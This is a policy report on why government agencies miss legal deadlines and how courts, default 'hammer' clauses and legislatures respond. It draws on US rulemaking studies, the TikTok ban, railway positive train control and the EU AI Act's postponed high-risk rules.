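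Many of these Acts said only that the department "may" make rules, so it broke no law by not making them. Of the 318 permissive Acts, 36% led to a rule. The other 72 contained an order, usually with the word "shall", and 63% of them led to a rule. The department had issued no rule under more than a third of the Acts containing orders, some of them for 20 years or more, yet over the same period it kept issuing rules that Congress had merely allowed. Yackee and Yackee take this as a hint that lack of staff or money was not the main cause, though they call the conclusion provisional. Their test favors the department because it counted any rule, whatever the rule contained.

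Congress set a deadline in just 27 of the 390 Acts that Yackee and Yackee studied, and in none before 1967. This is consistent with Gersen and O'Connell's finding, which they quote, that agencies make fewer than 10% of rules under a statutory deadline. In one of Yackee and Yackee's models, the chance of a rule is 60% with a deadline and 39% without, after controlling for factors such as the importance of the Act and the political situation. That would be a large effect, but the evidence for it is thin, as might be expected with only 27 Acts that had deadlines. The effect was not statistically significant in their simplest model, and in two fuller ones it was significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard.

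Lavertu and Yackee (2014), in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, studied rules that federal agencies had proposed over a ten-year period. Agencies were more likely to finish a proposed rule if it had a statutory deadline, but also more likely to finish it later than they had forecast.

This looks at odds with *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, in which Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines generally make agencies faster, though only modestly. Both results can be true, because Lavertu and Yackee measured lateness against the target date that the agency had published. Suppose that an agency with no deadline forecasts three years for a rule and takes three. Given a two-year deadline, it forecasts two years, because a longer forecast would announce a plan to break the law, and takes two and a half. The public gets the rule six months sooner than it would have without the deadline,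 but six months after the published date. Firms that planned around that date are worse off than if the agency had forecast two and a half years.

Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, studied every rule with a statutory deadline in the Unified Agenda from 1995 to 2012. They argue that an agency with many deadlines schedules its work around available staff and political feasibility, and pays attention to "political time" as well as the calendar. Agencies often miss the statutory deadline but still issue the rule before the next major election. Officials who support a rule have reason to do this because a new president may drop it. This suggests that legislators who want a rule finished should set its deadline well before an election, so that an agency running late still has time.

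### Congress chooses which rules get deadlines

A weakness of all these comparisons is that rules with deadlines differ from other rules before the agency starts work. Gersen and O'Connell found that Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, and that a handful of agencies receive the vast majority of deadlines.

This bias could make deadlines look either more or less effective than they are. An important rule may get the best staff and the agency head's attention, and would have moved quickly even without a deadline. In that case, the comparison overstates the deadline's effect. But important rules also tend to be harder to write and more likely to attract lawsuits, and Congress may set deadlines where it expects the agency to stall. If so, the deadline may save a good deal of time on rules that still take longer than the rest.

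*A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) examined deadlines in laws from 1995 to 2014 and the speed of rule-making from 1997 to 2014. The paper found that Congress was more likely to set deadlines when one party controlled both houses and the presidency. Agencies also finished rules faster in those periods, and faster still if the rules had deadlines. MacDonald and McGrath argue that a party in full control knows it will eventually lose an election and hurries to finish its rules first.

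The evidence suggests that deadlines work, but that they work best when the president already wants the rule. They are therefore less useful to a legislature worried that the executive dislikes its law. A Congress facing a president from the other party is the most likely to need a deadline, but it is also less likely to pass one.

Yackee and Yackee tried to correct for such differences with rough measures. For example, they counted how often scholars had cited each Act, as a sign of its importance, and how many proposals the department was already handling. A better test would need a law that ordered a batch of similar rules and set deadlines for only some of them, for reasons unrelated to the rules themselves. Without one, the fairest reading is that a deadline makes a rule somewhat more likely to appear and somewhat quicker, but nobody has measured the size of these effects well.

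### Do deadlines make rules worse?

Critics of deadlines argue that Congress sets impossible dates, and the figures support them. Atherley was surprised by how many deadlines required action within two years. At the Interior Department, the median time to a first proposed rule was 19 months for Acts that led to one. Agencies typically need another 500 to 600 days to finish a proposed rule, which brings the total to about three years. This total is rough because the two figures come from different agencies and decades, but an agency working at its usual pace would miss a two-year deadline for a final rule by about a year. Congress is therefore responsible for some of the missed deadlines Atherley counted. It could allow three years, or set a separate, earlier deadline for the proposal so that a slow start shows up sooner.

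Another objection to deadlines is that agencies in a hurry consult and analyse less. Gersen and O'Connell found that deadlines are associated with interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. Many courts also excuse an agency for skipping required procedures if it had a deadline to meet, which gives agencies a reason to use deadlines as an excuse. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* reviews further evidence. McLaughlin and Ellig found that the White House office that checks major rules spent less time on those with deadlines. Shapiro and Morrall graded about ten years of the EPA's published cost-benefit analyses and gave better grades when the agency and the White House had taken longer. Arthur Fraas, who worked in that office for decades, recalled that under a court-set deadline reviewers could look only at the largest questions.

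The selection problem applies to these findings too, but here it strengthens the critics' case. If Congress puts deadlines on the more important rules, the rules that need the longest review are getting a shorter one. Still, agencies don't have to rush when they can miss a deadline, and they missed more than half. The danger of a hurried rule is probably greatest when a court sets the date, because agencies mostly meet those dates. The harm from a hurried rule also depends on the hazard. An interim limit on a toxic dust protects people while the agency collects comments, and the agency can correct it later, but a badly drafted standard that forces factories to buy the wrong equipment is harder to undo. Drug reviews, where regulators decide on one product at a time, provide better evidence on whether speed harms decisions.

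The third complaint is that deadlines move staff from rules without dates to rules with them, whether or not those matter more. *Deadline Citizen Suits*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, makes the strongest version of this argument. Congress added deadlines and a right to sue to the Clean Air Act of 1970 to keep industry from capturing the regulator. The paper argues that Congress then set so many deadlines that other special interests have captured the regulator instead.

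Litigation does influence agencies' priorities. Atherley counted 244 court-set deadlines for the Fish and Wildlife Service, nearly all about petitions to protect particular species. One group, WildEarth Guardians, sued so often that the service negotiated a settlement with it and a joint plan for which species to consider first. Atherley considers this a success because Congress wanted outsiders to police the agency. Biologists at the service might disagree if they thought other species were more urgent.

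But agencies that set their own priorities don't follow Congress's either, as the Interior Department's twenty-year backlog shows. Whether a deadline distorts an agency's priorities or corrects them depends on whose priorities should count. Yackee and Yackee add that the Congress that ordered the rule may be long gone. An agency that ignores an old order may be doing what the present Congress would prefer, though in that case Congress could repeal the order.

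### Deadlines on the government's own use of AI

The US government has also set itself deadlines on artificial intelligence, and its early record was poor. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University, reviewed how agencies had implemented two executive orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The researchers found public evidence of implementation for fewer than 40% of the requirements. About 88% of the agencies they examined had not published a required plan on their powers to regulate AI. This method misses any duty that an agency performed without announcing it, but that does not affect the figure for the plans, which agencies had to publish.

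The Act gave the White House budget office 270 days to tell agencies how to use and buy AI, which put the deadline in September 2021. The office issued the guidance in March 2024, two and a half years late. In the meantime, agencies had to draw up lists of their AI systems without it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked those lists in December 2023. Twenty agencies had reported uses of AI, but only five had given complete information on each use.

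Agencies did better with President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which set dozens of short deadlines. In September 2024 the same auditors reported that agencies had carried out all 13 of the management and hiring requirements selected for checking. Those were mostly tasks such as setting up councils and issuing guidance, which are easier than writing binding rules. Biden was also still in office and could follow up on the deadlines, whereas most agencies' plans under President Trump's 2019 order had fallen due after Trump left office. When Trump returned in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, which cancelled any remaining deadlines.

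## What can be done when a government misses or ignores a deadline?

When an American agency misses a statutory deadline, somebody harmed by the delay can ask a federal court to order it to act. These lawsuits are slow, and plaintiffs lose most of those that end in an appeals court ruling, although agencies sometimes do the overdue work while a case is pending. Congress can make a lawsuit unnecessary by writing a hammer provision, a default rule that takes effect automatically if the agency misses its deadline. Neither device helps much when the law needs no further rules and the government declines to enforce it, as happened with the TikTok ban in 2025.

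### What a court can order

The right to sue comes from section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act, which directs courts to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Courts had long used an order called mandamus to make officials perform clear duties, and Congress largely carried that practice into the Act in 1946.

A plaintiff must point to a specific act that the law requires. The Supreme Court set this condition in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups had sued, claiming that the Bureau of Land Management let off-road vehicles damage federal land in Utah that Congress might one day protect as wilderness. The law required the bureau not to impair the land's suitability for that protection. The justices unanimously rejected the suit because the law set a goal and left the bureau to choose the means. A judge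 enforcing such a goal would have to keep deciding whether the bureau was managing the land well enough.

In 1996, Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) six months to write rules on connecting telephone networks. The Supreme Court cited this as an example of a duty that courts can enforce. A judge could have ordered the FCC to issue the rules promptly but could not have dictated their content. In the home battery example, a court could enforce a duty to "publish a fire test within 18 months" but not a duty to "keep home batteries safe".

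Some duties with a clear date also fall outside section 706(1). Gavoor and Platt (2025), in *Agency Delay and the Courts*, note that the section covers only final agency action, roughly a decision with legal consequences, and that a report to Congress arguably isn't one. A plaintiff might still seek mandamus, but would have to show harm from the missing report. A regulator that never publishes a review its statute requires may therefore be safe from lawsuits. Deadlines in executive orders are even harder to enforce. Mastrodimos (2023), in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*, notes that these orders routinely state that they create no enforceable rights, so nobody could have sued the agencies that ignored the AI orders of 2019 and 2020. Most courts do, however, enforce deadlines that agencies write into their own regulations.

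A missed deadline does not normally end the agency's power to act. The Supreme Court assumes that Congress wants a late rule rather than none, unless the statute clearly provides otherwise. Wu observes that the opposite reading would reward an agency that never wanted to write the rule.

If the plaintiff wins, the judge usually sets a new date and may require progress reports. An agency that ignores the order may be held in contempt. Wu cites research by the law professor Nicholas Parrillo, who found that courts do hold agencies in contempt but very rarely punish them. He found only four cases in which judges briefly jailed federal officials.

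### Who can sue

A plaintiff in an American federal court must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Wanting the government to obey the law is not enough. People waiting for a decision on their own application easily meet this requirement, and states sometimes do too. South Carolina sued over plutonium that the Energy Department had failed to remove from the state, and in 2018 an appeals court upheld an order requiring the department to remove at least one ton within two years.

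Safety rules are harder to sue over, because people often don't know in advance that a rule would protect them. If the battery regulator never writes its fire test, some families will lose their homes, but before the fires each family can show only a small extra risk. Public Citizen faced this problem when it challenged a standard for tyre-pressure warnings as too weak in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many cases against agencies. In 2007 the court required evidence that the weaker standard substantially increased the risk to the group's members, and that the members then faced a substantial probability of harm. Public Citizen could not provide it and lost the following year. In 2024 the Supreme Court added that an organisation cannot gain standing to sue by spending its own money to oppose a policy.

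As Sylvester points out in *Compelling Compliance*, firms that a rule would bind might be able to show a financial injury from delay. Usually, though, delay saves them money.

Many environmental laws let "any person" sue over a missed duty. Plaintiffs must still prove an injury to have standing, but wildlife groups can often do this through members who study or watch a particular species. Mastrodimos cites government auditors who counted 141 deadline suits over 1,441 species between 2005 and 2015. The number of lawsuits about a hazard therefore depends partly on whether a group has members who can prove an injury, which may have little to do with how dangerous the hazard is.

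### When a delay is unreasonable

The usual test for unreasonable delay comes from a dispute about telephone bills. In July 1979 the Telecommunications Research and Action Center (TRAC) and other groups asked the FCC to decide whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds for 1978. The FCC collected comments until the end of the year and then did nothing for almost five years, while its officials twice told a congressman when to expect a staff recommendation and missed both dates. Judge Harry Edwards (1984), in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, drew six factors from the D.C. Circuit's earlier cases:

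1. A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
2. A timetable set by Congress can help define what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. The court should consider what other work would suffer if the agency hurried.
5. The court should consider whose interests the delay harms, and how much.
6. A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency has done nothing improper.

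The court did not apply these factors to the FCC. After the groups sued, the FCC promised one decision by November 1984 and another by June 1985, and the court kept the case open until the agency had made both.

Edwards also held that when a statute sends challenges to a finished rule straight to an appeals court, as many do, a suit over delay in making the rule must go to the same court. Otherwise an agency could escape that court's review by never finishing the rule.

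Most appeals courts now use the TRAC factors or something close to them. The factors have no fixed weights, and results vary widely. Gavoor and Platt cite a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, which listed five-month delays that courts found unlawful and ten-year delays that they allowed. They also counted 103 published appeals opinions on section 706(1) between 1992 and 2022 and found that plaintiffs usually lose. This overstates the agencies' success because the count leaves out settlements, cases that ended when the agency acted, and unappealed trial court rulings.

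### Does a missed date settle the case?

The appeals courts disagree about whether a judge must order an agency to act once it has missed a statutory deadline. In the D.C. Circuit, a missed deadline counts against the agency but does not decide the case. In 1991 the drug maker Barr Laboratories complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was taking far longer than the 180 days the law allowed to decide on generic drugs. The court agreed that the FDA was breaking the law but refused to issue an order, because an order would have moved Barr ahead of other companies without shortening the queue.

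The Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, took the opposite view in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999). The Interior Department had missed its deadline to designate protected habitat for the Rio Grande silvery minnow and argued that it lacked the money. The court held that an agency that misses a fixed date has "unlawfully withheld" action, and that a judge must order it to act. On this reading, the six factors matter only where Congress set no date. The Fourth Circuit followed the same reading in the plutonium case.

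Sources disagree on how to classify the Ninth Circuit, on the west coast. Sylvester groups it with the Tenth because of a 2002 ruling on endangered species. Gavoor and Platt put it among the courts that use the TRAC factors, and cite a 2024 ruling in which the court read "withheld" to mean that the agency had decided not to act at all, rather than that it was late.

Sylvester defends the strict view, arguing that agencies have only the powers Congress gives them and that the deadline is one of the conditions on those powers. On this view, a judge who excuses a missed date because the agency has more urgent work is substituting the court's priorities for those of Congress. The Eighth Circuit made the main opposing argument in 2018, when it refused to order rules on livestock markets that a 2008 farm law had required within two years. It did not want to monitor every deadline Congress sets,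 and thought Congress was better placed to respond.

In practice, strict enforcement would give lawsuits even more influence over what agencies do first, as the queue in Barr shows. Courts in Washington had ordered the EPA to finish 33 sets of air-pollution rules by 2020, and the agency had little capacity left when another group sued over nine more. Strict enforcement would do less damage if Congress set fewer deadlines and paid for the work. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to decide on a waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but Congress stopped funding the work.

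In that case, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut down its review with $11.1 million unspent. In 2013 Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote the decision ordering it to resume, reasoning that an agency cannot disregard a law it dislikes while it has money to carry it out. Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought the money would pay for little more than unpacking the files and packing them up again. The D.C. Circuit is more willing to intervene when an agency openly refuses to act than when it is merely slow.

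The strict courts also have some flexibility, because a judge who must issue an order can still choose the new date. In the minnow case, the Tenth Circuit told the department to act as soon as possible, regardless of its other priorities under the Endangered Species Act. The main difference is that a plaintiff in a strict court can expect to win an order, which makes the lawsuit worth bringing and gives the agency a reason to settle.

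### Acting before the judges rule

An agency can end a lawsuit at any time by doing what the plaintiff asked for. Baoming Chen, a Chinese citizen living in the United States, applied in April 2021 for a waiver he needed for a family visa. He sued after nearly two years, and a judge dismissed his case in June 2024. He appealed on Friday 2 August, and the immigration agency approved the waiver the following Monday. The appeals court then dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide.

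Chen's lawyers asked the Supreme Court in February to let such cases continue and to replace the TRAC factors with the Act's own words (Tutt, Callahan and colleagues, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). They argue that agencies can keep the appeals courts from ever reconsidering the test by acting once a case reaches those courts. This is an advocate's account, and the timing of one approval doesn't prove that agencies do this deliberately. But they do have an incentive, because an agency that gives in to one applicant avoids a ruling that might help thousands.

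The same incentive can help everyone when the plaintiff wants a safety rule. Cameron Gulbransen was two years old when his father accidentally backed a car over him in 2002. The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act, signed on 28 February 2008, ordered the Transportation Department to widen the area behind a car that the driver must be able to see. The department had one year to start work and until 28 February 2011 to issue a final rule. If the secretary found that he could not meet a deadline, he could set a new one and explain why to two committees of Congress.

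The department proposed a rule in December 2010 that would in practice require rear cameras. The secretary then repeatedly used the clause to move the deadline. A draft final rule went to the White House budget office in November 2011 and stayed there until the department withdrew it in June 2013 to do more research. The new deadline was January 2015.

On 25 September 2013, Cameron's father, another parent and three safety groups asked the Second Circuit in New York for an order. They had a fair case under the TRAC factors, because the law set a deadline and young children were dying. The government could reply that Congress had let the secretary move the deadline, and that the cameras would cost carmakers hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The court never decided the case, because the department issued the final rule on 31 March 2014, the day before the hearing. Carmakers had to start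 fitting the equipment to some new vehicles in May 2016 and to all of them by May 2018.

The rule came three years and one month after the original deadline, and nine months before the date the secretary had last promised. The lawsuit probably explains much of that nine-month gain. The department estimated that the rule would save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle on the road complied. At that rate, a three-year delay would lead to about 170 to 210 more deaths over time, although the real number is lower because carmakers were already putting cameras in many new models. Much of the delay came from the clause that let the secretary move the date, which required an explanation to Congress but set no limit on how often he could use it.

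A court order can be quicker. In the lead-dust case, the Ninth Circuit ruled in December 2017 that the EPA had delayed unreasonably, and gave it 90 days to propose a new standard and a year after that to finish. The EPA issued the final rule in June 2019, eighteen months after the ruling, having failed to do so for more than eight years before it.

### Two hammer provisions

Congress can write a law so that a missed deadline triggers a ban, as it did in the 1984 hazardous-waste amendments. It wanted factories to treat toxic waste before burying it, and told the EPA to set treatment standards for one group of wastes after another between November 1986 and May 1990. If the EPA missed a date, the law restricted the burial of those wastes, and after May 1990 it banned burying any listed waste that still had no standard. The EPA met the dates, sometimes on the last day. It signed the final and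 largest set of standards on 8 May 1990, the day the full ban would have begun.

Most deadlines in the same law had no hammer, which allows a rough comparison. The law told the EPA to issue standards by March 1985 for certain underground tanks holding hazardous waste. The EPA missed the date and an environmental group sued. A judge set a new deadline of June 1986 and called a delay of sixteen months "highly irresponsible". He also found that the White House budget office had contributed to it. The EPA was therefore more than a year late with the tank standards, although it had issued the more difficult burial standards on time. The hammer gave it a good reason to put burial first, but it may simply have cared more about burial.

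The hammer was weaker for the first two of the final three groups of wastes. Firms could go on burying a waste that had no standard if they certified that no practical treatment was available. The EPA left many of the harder wastes in those groups until 1990, when the full ban was about to take effect. It wrote the last standards in haste, and in 1992 the D.C. Circuit struck down part of them.

The food-labelling law of 1990 had a milder hammer, which made the FDA's own proposals binding if its final rules were late. The FDA published its proposals in November 1991 but missed the deadline of 8 November 1992 for final rules because the health and agriculture departments were still arguing about the label, so the proposals became binding automatically. President George H. W. Bush settled the argument within weeks, and the FDA announced its final rules on 2 December and published them in January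 1993. Opponents inside the government had little to gain from more delay, because blocking the final rules would no longer have kept the old labels in place.

A chemical company that buries its waste normally saves money every month the EPA is late, but under the 1984 hammer, a missed deadline might leave it with nowhere to put the waste. That gives it a reason to send the EPA data on what treatment can achieve, and to complain to the White House if budget officials hold up the standards. The company still wants a lenient rule, but it also wants the rule on time. Mortgage lenders behaved similarly in Lipton's example.

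Sylvester doubts that hammers are a general solution, because a default rule written without an agency's expertise may be a bad one and a divided Congress may not agree on any default. Hammers also make hurried rules more likely. She prefers strict enforcement by the courts. But a lawsuit needs a plaintiff with standing and can take years, as the rear-visibility case shows. Congress can also write a crude default without solving the technical problem, as it did with "no burial without a standard," which required no knowledge of chemistry. Her objection to defaults written without expertise is strongest where a crude one would stop something essential, such as a medicine.

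Congress can also penalise the agency itself. Wu mentions a 1988 appropriations law that withheld part of the budget of some Transportation Department offices until a final rule appeared. She favours a reward instead, with courts reviewing a rule less strictly if the agency issued it on time. She accepts that this would suit an understaffed agency but not one that opposes the law, since it would give hostile officials more freedom over the rule's content.

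### A ban that nobody enforced

The TikTok law needed no further rules to take effect. Congress passed it in April 2024 because it feared that the Chinese government could use the video app, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. From 19 January 2025, app stores and hosting companies could not lawfully support TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance had sold it. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline.

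TikTok responded to the deadline by shutting down for American users on the evening of 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. The two stores faced fines of up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for about 170 million American users. TikTok returned the next day, after Donald Trump promised to protect the companies once he took office. On 20 January he ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He did not use the extension the law provided, and there was no binding agreement to sell TikTok. Apple and Google restored the app in February, after the attorney general, Pam Bondi, assured them in writing that they faced no liability. Four more orders extended the pause to January 2026.

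Nobody obtained a court order to enforce the TikTok law during that year, for several reasons. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, because officials must choose which cases deserve their time. The TikTok law required the attorney general to pursue penalties only if an investigation found a violation, and she did not investigate. The law gave nobody else the power to seek penalties.

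Standing was a further obstacle, because a user worried about data collection had a fear shared by millions. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that even states could not sue to make the federal government arrest more people under immigration law. Rivals that had lost advertising to TikTok would have had a better claim to standing, but Google was among the companies the president's orders protected, and Meta, which owns Instagram, did not sue.

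ByteDance eventually gave up control of TikTok's American business, which a new joint venture took over on 22 January 2026. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. Some members of Congress doubted that the deal satisfied the law, which also forbids cooperation with the former owner on the algorithm that selects videos. The president had the power to decide whether it did, and he had already approved the deal.

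The threat of a ban probably helped to produce the sale of TikTok, as a hammer clause is meant to, but the sale came a year late and on terms the president chose. ByteDance and the app stores stood to lose heavily, and they could press a president who had the power to suspend the penalty. A waste company in 1990 could not rely on a friendly EPA in the same way, because the hazardous-waste law lets private citizens sue firms that break it.

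### What makes a deadline bite

The most effective feature of an order to write rules is a default that takes effect if the deadline is missed and hurts someone able to press for action. The best evidence for this is a single comparison, between the burial and tank standards. This kind of default, called a hammer, also needs no court order, and it gives the industry a reason to lobby for the rule to be finished.

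Having a party able to sue comes second. Agencies meet court-set deadlines far more often than those set by Congress, but getting a court to set one can take years. For a ban that applies directly to firms, a party able to sue comes ahead of a hammer (a consequence written into the law for missing the deadline), because the government can waive a penalty that only it can collect. Naming a definite act comes last. Most of the deadlines that agencies miss already name one, so this achieves little alone, but neither a lawsuit nor a hammer can work without it.

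The Home Battery Safety Act could ban the sale of untested batteries from a fixed date, whether or not the regulator had published its test, and let rival makers sue anyone who broke the ban. A firm that had paid for safer cells could show lost sales, which would give it standing and a reason to sue even if the government preferred to wait.

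## What happens when a start date arrives before industry or regulators are ready?

When a start date arrives and much of an industry cannot comply, the legislature often moves the date. Congress gave American railroads up to five more years to install an automatic braking system. The EU put off its rules for high-risk AI six days before the first of them were due to start. Colorado postponed its AI Act, then replaced it with a narrower law that starts even later. Firms know that legislatures can move dates, and they consider this when deciding how early to prepare.

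### Automatic braking on American railways

Positive train control uses a computer on the locomotive to track the train's position and speed, warn the driver of a speed limit or stop signal ahead, and apply the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, asked the railway regulator to study the idea in 1970, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Railroads Successfully Implement Positive Train Control Technology Two Days Before Extended Deadline*. The idea made little headway in Congress for more than thirty years. In September 2008 a Metrolink commuter train hit a freight train at Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died. Within weeks Congress ordered railroads to have the system working by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or the most poisonous chemicals.

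Seven years proved too short because each railroad had to fit equipment to its locomotives and along its track, then test it in regular service. Trains also run on other companies' tracks, so the railroads' equipment had to be compatible. Government agencies added to the delay. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) published its technical rules only in January 2010, and in 2013 the Federal Communications Commission held up installation of thousands of radio poles while it reviewed their effect on historic and tribal sites.

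GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) warned Congress that most railroads expected to miss the deadline. By September 2015, according to a later GAO report with the same main title, 20 of the 29 railroads reviewed expected to finish one to five years late, and three had no completion date. Five small railroads expected to have the system running on their own tracks in time, but they could not be sure of using it fully because other companies' trains shared those tracks.

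On 12 May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people and injuring more than 200. Safety experts believe positive train control would have prevented the derailment, according to Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension*. Lawmakers' effort to extend the deadline for positive train control stalled after the crash, according to METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015).

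That autumn the railroads warned of nationwide shutdowns. The head of the public transport association predicted a "transportation crisis" and said a major network needs about eight weeks to close in an orderly way, as METRO Magazine reported. Congress therefore had until about the end of October to act. The Obama administration also considered the deadline unworkable and had asked for an extension, according to Railway Age's *GAO report confirms need for PTC deadline extension*. Both houses passed an extension overwhelmingly, and the president signed it on 29 October.

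The threat was credible because so many railroads were late. The FRA could have fined a single late railroad, but enforcing the deadline against two-thirds of the industry, including the largest freight carriers, would have stopped commuters from getting to work and chlorine from reaching water treatment plants. The railroads knew that the government would probably not impose a penalty that fell mainly on the public.

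Reyes (2018), the FRA's chief counsel, told a House committee that the Act moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and required the FRA to give until the end of 2020 to any railroad that met certain criteria, such as having installed all its equipment. A transport law signed five weeks after the Act contained language that could in effect push the deadline to the end of 2020, according to a New York Times report summarised by BLET (2015), the locomotive engineers' union.

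Most railroads used the extra two years. Only four had finished by the end of 2018. One of them, Metrolink, was the first passenger railroad to do so, as Mass Transit's *FRA* notes. Another 33 railroads, and three that run only on other companies' tracks, asked for the longer schedule, according to Mass Transit's *All railroads make PTC statutory deadline*. No others finished in 2019, and GAO found that software and supplier problems were getting worse as schedules tightened. On 29 December 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it.

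Five people died in two Amtrak crashes during the extension. On 18 December 2017, a train derailed near DuPont, Washington, after entering a 30-mile-an-hour curve at 78, killing three passengers. It was the first day of passenger service on that route, and positive train control was not yet operating there. Under the original deadline, the route could not lawfully have opened without it. Installing the system also created risks. In February 2018, an Amtrak train in South Carolina hit a parked freight train, killing two crew members, on a stretch where the signals were off so that workers could install positive train control.

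The order to install the system clearly worked, since the railroads did in twelve years what decades of study had not achieved. It is harder to tell whether the 2015 deadline sped them up. In 2015 the freight railroads asked to have until the end of 2018 to install the equipment and until the end of 2020 to finish testing it. They got those dates and met them, which suggests that Congress simply adopted the industry's timetable. But the industry drew up that timetable after seven years of work towards the 2015 deadline. If the original Act had set a 2020 deadline, some railroads would probably have started later and might then have asked for 2025. This is a guess, because there was no comparable group of American railroads without the deadline.

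The extension was better designed than the original deadline. The 2008 Act set only one deadline, for the finished system. The 2015 Act added steps that the FRA could check at the end of 2018 and barred it from extending the deadline past 2020. Even so, the checks nearly came too late to help. In 2018 GAO found that as many as two-thirds of the 29 commuter railroads might not have left enough time for two key steps, and by 21 September only one passenger railroad had applied for an extension.

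### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. The most demanding apply to "high-risk" systems, whose makers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Some of these systems stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Others are part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the start dates.

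| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as manipulative AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, unchanged for new ones |
| High-risk rules, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
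| High-risk rules, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad, and the Act relies on technical standards to define them in practice. A firm that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many national governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission also missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

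In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause to the EU's AI Act. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause or grace period. But on 19 November the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a delay, citing missing standards, guidance and compliance tools, and the late appointment of national authorities and of the bodies that assess products. More than 120 campaign groups and trade unions had warned that month that the Commission's wider digital package would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history.

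The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start only after it had formally decided that enough support was available, which could mean standards, guidelines or technical specifications written by the Commission. Makers of stand-alone systems would then have six months to comply, and makers of products would have twelve. Without such a decision, the rules would start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products.

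Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, kept those two latest dates and removed the mechanism that could have brought the start forward. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but it slipped because they disagreed about AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied on 2 August. Until late July, a firm that followed the published law had to be ready for an August start.

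The new dates also exempt some systems permanently. The high-risk rules cover a system first sold before they start only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2027, before the rules start that December, can therefore keep selling it unchanged without meeting the requirements. The sixteen-month delay lets more systems qualify for this exemption and gives firms a reason to launch before the rules start. The exemption will matter less for software that changes often. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

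### A conditional start or a fixed one

The Commission's proposal amounted to a commencement power with a backstop date. Its main attraction is that a duty starts when firms can meet it, without another law if the preparations take longer than expected. It could also have started the rules sooner. If the Commission had found the standards ready on 2 January 2027, the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied from 2 July, five months before the date fixed in the adopted law.

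The drawback is that firms cannot plan around an unknown date. Six months is a short time to redesign a system, hire staff and rewrite contracts, so a cautious firm would have had to start work before the Commission decided. The Commission would also have had wide discretion, because guidelines alone might have counted as enough support. A firm that disagreed could have challenged the decision in court.

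Conditional start dates create another problem when the regulated industry helps write the standards that trigger its duties. Experts from technology companies sit on the standards committees, so under the Commission's proposal a slow committee would have postponed its members' own obligations. A fixed date gives companies a reason to finish the standards, because a firm that has no standard by December 2027 must work out for itself how to comply. This is a mild version of the hammer that made waste companies want the Environmental Protection Agency to finish its rules.

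Parliament and the Council cite legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays as their reasons in the preamble to the new law. They also call on the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time", but the preamble does not bind the Commission, and neither it nor the standards bodies face consequences if they are late again. The binding part of the law sets some new deadlines, but they leave little time. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how firms should monitor their systems after sale, three months before the first high-risk rules start.

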